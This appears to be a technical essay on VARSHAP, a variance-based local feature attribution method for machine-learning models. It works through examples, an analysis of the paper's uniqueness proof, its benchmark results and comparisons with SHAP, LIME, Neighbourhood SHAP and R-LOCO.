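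## VARSHAP, a local attribution method based on variance

A variance game can also explain a single prediction. VARSHAP, which Gajewski and colleagues proposed in June 2025, randomly perturbs the input and divides the resulting variance of the output among the features. It is meant to keep the model's behaviour on distant data from affecting the explanation, which Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem showed can happen with SHAP and integrated gradients.

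Scoring features by variance predates VARSHAP. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) used Sobol' indices to explain models that process images. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) proposed tracking how the variance of the target changes as a model receives more features, because SHAP's positive and negative scores cancel when averaged over a dataset. VARSHAP instead measures the variance around the input being explained.

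### Calculating the scores

VARSHAP draws random inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input $x$. Each feature varies independently with variance $\alpha\hat\sigma_i^2$, where $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is the feature's variance in the training data. The user chooses $\alpha$, and a smaller value keeps the samples closer to $x$.

For each subset $S$, the method fixes the features in $S$ at their actual values, lets the others vary and measures the variance of the output, $v(S)$. A feature's score is its average reduction of this variance, with the usual Shapley weights:

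$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S) - v(S \cup \{i\})\big]$$

Take the running example, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, at the input (1, 1), and let each feature vary with variance 1. If $u$ and $w$ are the random changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$, the output is

$$4 + 3u + 2w + uw$$

| Fixed features | What still varies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| none | $3u + 2w + uw$ | 14 |
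| $x_1$ | $2w$ | 4 |
| $x_2$ | $3u$ | 9 |
| both | nothing | 0 |

Fixing $x_1$ removes 10 units of variance if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 9.5. Fixing $x_2$ removes 5 or 4, so its score is 4.5. The scores add up to all 14 units.

The formula above follows the paper's appendix. The main text reverses the subtraction, which gives −9.5 and −4.5. Sorting those scores from highest to lowest would rank the features in the wrong order.

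Under either convention, features can have scores with opposite signs. Suppose a model outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (0, 0), again with unit variances, fixing $x_1$ makes the output always equal $x_2$, which raises its variance from 0.68 to 1. With the appendix's convention, $x_1$ scores −0.16 and $x_2$ scores 0.84. The negative score means the current value of $x_1$ makes the output more sensitive to $x_2$. With the main text's convention, only $x_1$ would have a positive score.

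### Why VARSHAP can't use the average

The prediction game would fail with this perturbation. The random values average to the input itself, so for a linear model

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] = f(x)$$

whichever features are fixed. All the payoffs are equal, and every feature scores zero. The same happens in the running example, because $uw$ averages to zero and all four payoffs are 4. Curvature is needed to produce a nonzero score. For the model $x^2$ at $x = 1$, the average output is 2 and the actual output is 1, so the feature scores −1, although raising it would raise the output.

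Other payoffs that are linear in the model generally don't avoid this problem if they depend only on the distribution of the outputs. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Do law-invariant linear functionals collapse to the mean?*, prove that any bounded linear payoff of this kind is a multiple of the average, apart from specially constructed exceptions. For intuition, suppose there are two equally likely outputs. A linear payoff is a weighted sum of them, and swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the weights must be equal. Liebrich (2026), in *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals*, reviews related results in which weaker conditions, such as local linearity, also leave only the average.

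This result rules out only a particular kind of linear payoff, so local methods can still be linear. SmoothGrad, which Agarwal and colleagues matched to a version of LIME, uses the same centred noise and is linear in the model. The result does not apply to SmoothGrad because its scores are based on covariances with the features, so they depend on which input produced which output. In the running example, VARSHAP's 14 units are made up of 9 and 4, the squares of SmoothGrad's scores, and one unit from the interaction, which VARSHAP splits equally between the features.

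### Is squaring the only choice?

Gajewski and colleagues argue that once the average is ruled out, variance is the only suitable measure. They start from shift invariance: adding a constant to the model's output shouldn't change the features' relative importance. They conclude that the payoff must have the form

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]\big)\Big]$$

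where $d$ is a continuous function of the output's deviation from its average. They then impose three conditions on $d$, along with the normalisation $d(1) = 1$:

- Zero property: $d(0) = 0$.
- Sign independence: $d(-x) = d(x)$.
- Additivity: if $A$ and $B$ are independent deviations, then $\mathbb{E}[d(A+B)] = \mathbb{E}[d(A)] + \mathbb{E}[d(B)]$.

For the proof, let $A$ be $s$ or $-s$ with equal probability, and let $B$ be $t$ or $-t$. Additivity and sign independence then require

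$$\tfrac12\big[d(s+t) + d(s-t)\big] = d(s) + d(t)$$

Setting $s = t = 0$ gives $d(0) = 0$, so the zero property follows from the other conditions. Setting $s = t$ gives $d(2t) = 4d(t)$, and repeating the argument gives $d(kt) = k^2d(t)$ for every whole number $k$. The rule extends to fractions and, by continuity, to all numbers. With $d(1) = 1$, the only solution is $d(x) = x^2$.

The other two conditions are both needed. Dropping additivity would allow the absolute deviation, $|x|$. If $A$ and $B$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and are independent, each has an average absolute deviation of 1, and their sum also has an average of 1. Two features that act separately would share 1 unit of credit instead of getting 1 each. Additivity therefore provides separability when the perturbations are independent. Dropping sign independence would allow $x^3$, because the average cubes of independent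 deviations also add up.

But the proof doesn't justify the form it starts from. Shift invariance implies that the payoff depends only on the distribution of the deviations, not that it is the average of some function $d$. One counterexample is the fourth cumulant:

$$\kappa_4 = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^4\big] - 3\,\mathrm{Var}[f]^2$$

It doesn't change if a constant is added to the model's output or the output's sign is reversed. It is zero if the output doesn't vary, and it adds up over independent parts. It lies outside the assumed form because it subtracts the square of the variance.

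In the nineteenth century, the Danish statistician Thiele noticed these properties in the variance and looked for all measures that share them. According to *A Characterization of the Cumulants as Continuous Moment-Based Statistics* (de la Cerda, 2026), any measure that depends continuously on finitely many moments and adds up over independent parts is a weighted sum of cumulants. The first cumulant is the average, the second is the variance and the third measures asymmetry. Shift invariance excludes the first, and sign independence excludes the third and all other odd cumulants. That leaves weighted sums of the even cumulants, which are the variance, the fourth, the sixth and so on.

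The fourth cumulant would still be a poor choice for VARSHAP. With Gaussian perturbations, a linear model's output is Gaussian and its fourth cumulant is zero, so every feature would score zero, as in the prediction game. In the running example, both features would score 81, entirely because of the interaction. The fourth cumulant can also be negative. For example, it is −2 for an output equally likely to be 1 or −1. Variance is therefore a sensible choice, but the paper's conditions don't make it the only one.

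Shift invariance doesn't exclude the prediction game either. Adding a constant to the model changes every payoff by the same amount, and Shapley values depend only on differences between payoffs. Sign independence rules it out, so the case against the average depends on choosing to ignore direction. A user who wants to know whether a feature raised or lowered the output has no reason to accept that condition.

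### A change in a distant group

Gajewski and colleagues tested VARSHAP's locality on simulated patients in three groups. Group A has 1,000 patients, and groups B and C have 5,000 each. In the first dataset, every patient's outcome is $x_1 + 0.2x_2$. In the second, group C's outcome is $x_1 - 0.05x_1x_2$ instead. They explained the prediction for a patient at (0, 0), the centre of group A, where the correct model is the same for both datasets.

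SHAP's scores changed considerably, with the score of $x_1$ rising and that of $x_2$ going from positive to negative. VARSHAP's and LIME's scores stayed about the same. LIME doesn't use a variance payoff, so a method can pass this test without one. The results were similar for trained neural networks and the exact formulas, so training error doesn't explain them.

SHAP explains how the patient's prediction differs from the average, and group C contains 45% of the patients, so the explanation should change when group C does. But a doctor who wants to know how this patient's own measurements affect the prediction needs an explanation that doesn't depend on group C.

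Distant data can still affect VARSHAP's scores, because the method sets the size of each perturbation from the feature's variance in the whole training set. The experiment changed the outcomes in group C, which doesn't affect those variances. If new patients elsewhere raised the training variance of $x_1$ from 1 to 4, the scores in the running example would change from 9.5 and 4.5 to 38 and 6, even if the model stayed the same. A user can avoid this by basing the perturbation sizes on knowledge of the features, such as how much a patient's temperature normally varies in a day.

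### An irrelevant feature

In the second case study, the outcome is $|x_1 + x_2|$ and a third feature, $x_3$, has no effect. Near the kink where $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, LIME gave $x_3$ a substantial score. VARSHAP and SHAP both gave it scores near zero, so this study is no reason to prefer variance to the prediction game.

Gajewski and colleagues blame LIME's assumption that the model is locally linear, but that can't be the full explanation. With enough samples, the linear fit in Agarwal and colleagues' version of LIME gives $x_3$ a score of exactly zero, because $x_3$ has no covariance with the output. On the kink, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also zero, because the slopes on the two sides cancel, so any sampling noise in the score of $x_3$ would look large by comparison.

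Variance has an advantage over these linear fits on the kink. At (0, 0, 0) with unit variances, VARSHAP gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ about 0.36 each, correctly identifying them as the features that matter. With the same perturbation, the prediction game also identifies them, giving each about −0.56. The negative sign also shows that the output is lower at the input than around it.

### The benchmark

The paper's main experiment follows the design of LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) that ranks explanation methods on many metrics. It uses three datasets (handwritten digits, wine quality and measurements from people with Parkinson's disease), with two neural networks and a random forest for each. The experiment compares VARSHAP with LIME and with KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to sampled subsets. It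 ranks eight methods, counting different settings separately, and 1 is the best rank.

VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39 at perturbation widths of 0.6 and 1.0, and 3.64 at its third width, 0.3. KernelSHAP had an average rank of 3.74 when it sampled missing values from the data and 4.86 when it set them to zero. The three versions of LIME had average ranks between 5.51 and 5.81.

Grouping the metrics by what they measure shows where VARSHAP's lead comes from. The first four rows below are averages of the paper's ranks for individual metrics.

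| Metrics | VARSHAP, width 0.6 | VARSHAP, width 1.0 | KernelSHAP, sampled data | Best LIME overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, random replacement values | 2.84 | 2.63 | 2.09 | 6.59 |
| Faithfulness, "black" replacement values | 4.88 | 5.42 | 6.21 | 3.13 |
| Robustness | 3.52 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 5.71 |
| Complexity | 2.37 | 1.96 | 4.22 | 6.37 |
| Overall rank in the paper | 3.39 | 3.39 | 3.74 | 5.51 |

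Faithfulness metrics check whether replacing the values of high-scoring features affects the output. With random replacement values, KernelSHAP came first on all three of these metrics. One of the three is monotonicity correlation, where the paper's text lists VARSHAP as the leader, but the table gives KernelSHAP 2.00 and the best version of VARSHAP 2.50. With "black" replacement values, the order almost reversed and versions of LIME came first. These results don't identify a most faithful method, because the ranking depends on how the metric removes a feature.

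VARSHAP did better on robustness and complexity, but its design gives it an advantage on both. Robustness metrics penalise scores that change when the input moves slightly. For the model $3x_1$, where $x_1$ averages 0 in the data, moving $x_1$ from 1 to 1.2 changes its SHAP value from 3 to 3.6. Its variance score stays the same because the slope is the same at both points. Complexity metrics reward explanations that concentrate credit on a few features, and variance scores do this because squaring widens the gaps between features. A shorter explanation may be easier to read, but squaring SHAP values would have the same effect.

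The size of VARSHAP's lead also depends on how one combines the metrics. A plain average of the twelve ranks in the detailed table gives 3.40 for VARSHAP at a width of 0.6 and 4.12 for KernelSHAP, so the overall ranks must use some other weighting. Because the metrics disagree so much, someone choosing a method should look at the metric closest to their task.

### Locality or variance?

VARSHAP differs from SHAP by varying the features around the input instead of across the data, and by using variance instead of the average output. The experiments always change both together, so we can't tell from them which change helps. The running example has four possible combinations at (1, 1), and each feature in the data is again 0 or 1 with equal probability.

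| Payoff | Features vary across the data | Features vary around the input |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 1.375 and 0.875 | 0 and 0 |
| Variance | 1.72 and 0.47 | 9.5 and 4.5 |

The zeros in the top right result from centring the perturbation exactly on the input, so they don't show that a local method has to change the payoff as well. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposed Neighbourhood SHAP four years before VARSHAP. The method keeps the average output as the payoff and gives more weight to data points near the input. These neighbours needn't average to the input, so even a linear model can get nonzero scores. The method also stays linear in the model, because the weights depend only on the data.

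Neighbourhood SHAP can reveal local effects that ordinary SHAP misses. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a bike-rental model's prediction for a very hot day. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score, since people generally rent more bikes in warm weather. With a narrow neighbourhood, the score became negative, which agrees with a slight negative correlation between temperature and rentals among similarly hot days. VARSHAP could report that temperature mattered on that day, but not that its effect had reversed.

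Neighbourhood SHAP would have been the most useful addition to VARSHAP's benchmark, because the two methods differ mainly in their payoffs. SmoothGrad would also have been useful, since it can use the same perturbation.

A different method provides better evidence for locality. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, start with LOCO, which measures how much worse predictions become without a feature. Their version, R-LOCO, groups data points whose features matter in similar ways and averages the importance within each group. One test model outputs $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or negative, and $x_3 + x_4$ when it is positive. R-LOCO found 97% of the features that mattered locally, compared with 50% for LOCO, 41% for SHAP and 53% for LIME. Both versions of LOCO use squared error, so the gain over LOCO comes from making it local. However, a model with two distinct regions suits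 R-LOCO particularly well. On a more complicated model with interactions, it found 67%, while LOCO again found 50%.

Amoukou and Brunel also describe a case where squared scores fail. If the model outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is zero or positive and $-x_2$ when $x_1$ is negative, squared importance is the same in both regions, so R-LOCO can't separate them. They suggest adding signed errors to the information R-LOCO uses for grouping.

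A VARSHAP user could do something similar without running the model again. The SmoothGrad scores require only the covariance between each feature and the output, which can be computed from the samples already drawn with no features fixed. In the running example, the user would get variance scores of 9.5 and 4.5 alongside average slopes of 3 and 2. The slopes show the direction of each feature's effect and can be added across models, while the variance scores include the interaction.

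Other recent work has used variance without VARSHAP's local perturbation. *Feature Attribution for Deep Learning Models through Total Variance Decomposition* (Jin, Zhu and Fletcher, 2026) scores a feature by the share of the variance in a model's decisions that it explains. It calculates this share from test data when there is enough.

### Choosing the perturbation width

The width determines what VARSHAP measures. If both features in the running example vary with variance $s$, their scores are

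$$\phi_1 = 9s + \tfrac12 s^2, \qquad \phi_2 = 4s + \tfrac12 s^2$$

| Variance $s$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Share of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 69% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 9 | 121.5 | 76.5 | 61% |
| 100 | 5,900 | 5,400 | 52% |

At small widths, the scores are almost proportional to the squared slopes, 9 and 4, so for a smooth model the gradient would give the same information and also show the direction of each feature's effect. At large widths, the interaction dominates and the features look almost equally important. The scores also grow quickly with width, so it makes little sense to compare them across studies that use different widths.

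Gajewski and colleagues conclude that precise tuning isn't critical, because VARSHAP ranked well at all three widths they tested. But one of the two best widths, 1.0, is hardly local, since each feature then varies as much around the input as it does in the training data. In Amoukou and Brunel's two-region model, where the features are uniform between −1 and 1, 19% of samples around an input with $x_6 = 0.5$ would fall in the other region. With a standard deviation 0.3 times as large, only 0.2% would. Since the wide version did as well in the benchmark as a narrower one, the good ranks are weak evidence for locality.

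A very small width can work badly for decision trees. A tree has the same output everywhere in a leaf, so if almost no samples leave the leaf, every feature scores close to zero. Gaussian noise also makes no sense for categories such as blood type, and the researchers removed a categorical column from the Parkinson's data.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of widths instead of relying on a single width. Neighbourhood SHAP needs no extra model runs for this, because changing the width only reweights data points it has already used. With Gaussian perturbations, each new width normally requires new samples and new runs.

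### Correlated features

By default, VARSHAP varies the features independently even if they are correlated in the data. Suppose the model is $x_1 - x_2$, each feature has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Independent perturbations give each feature a score of 1, for a total variance of 2. If the features varied together as they do in the data, the total would be only 0.2, because their changes would mostly cancel. VARSHAP's total would therefore be ten times the variance the output is likely to have.

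Changing features independently can also create inputs unlike any in the data, such as a tall patient with a child's weight. A narrow perturbation makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. Gajewski and colleagues list independent perturbations as a limitation, and suggest that more realistic ones might also protect VARSHAP against models designed to fool explanation methods. Neighbourhood SHAP already offers some protection. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested it on a model that used only race to predict reoffending for realistic inputs, but switched to an unrelated feature for unrealistic ones. With a narrow neighbourhood, the unrelated feature had no effect on the explanation, and race received a larger share of the credit than with KernelSHAP.

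VARSHAP's definition also allows conditional perturbations, which take the values of the fixed features into account. For $x_1 - x_2$, these give each feature a score of 0.1, for a correct total of 0.2. But, like Shapley effects, they can give credit to a correlated feature that the model ignores. The independent version is therefore better for finding out which features the model uses, and the conditional version is better for finding out which measurements would narrow down the prediction.
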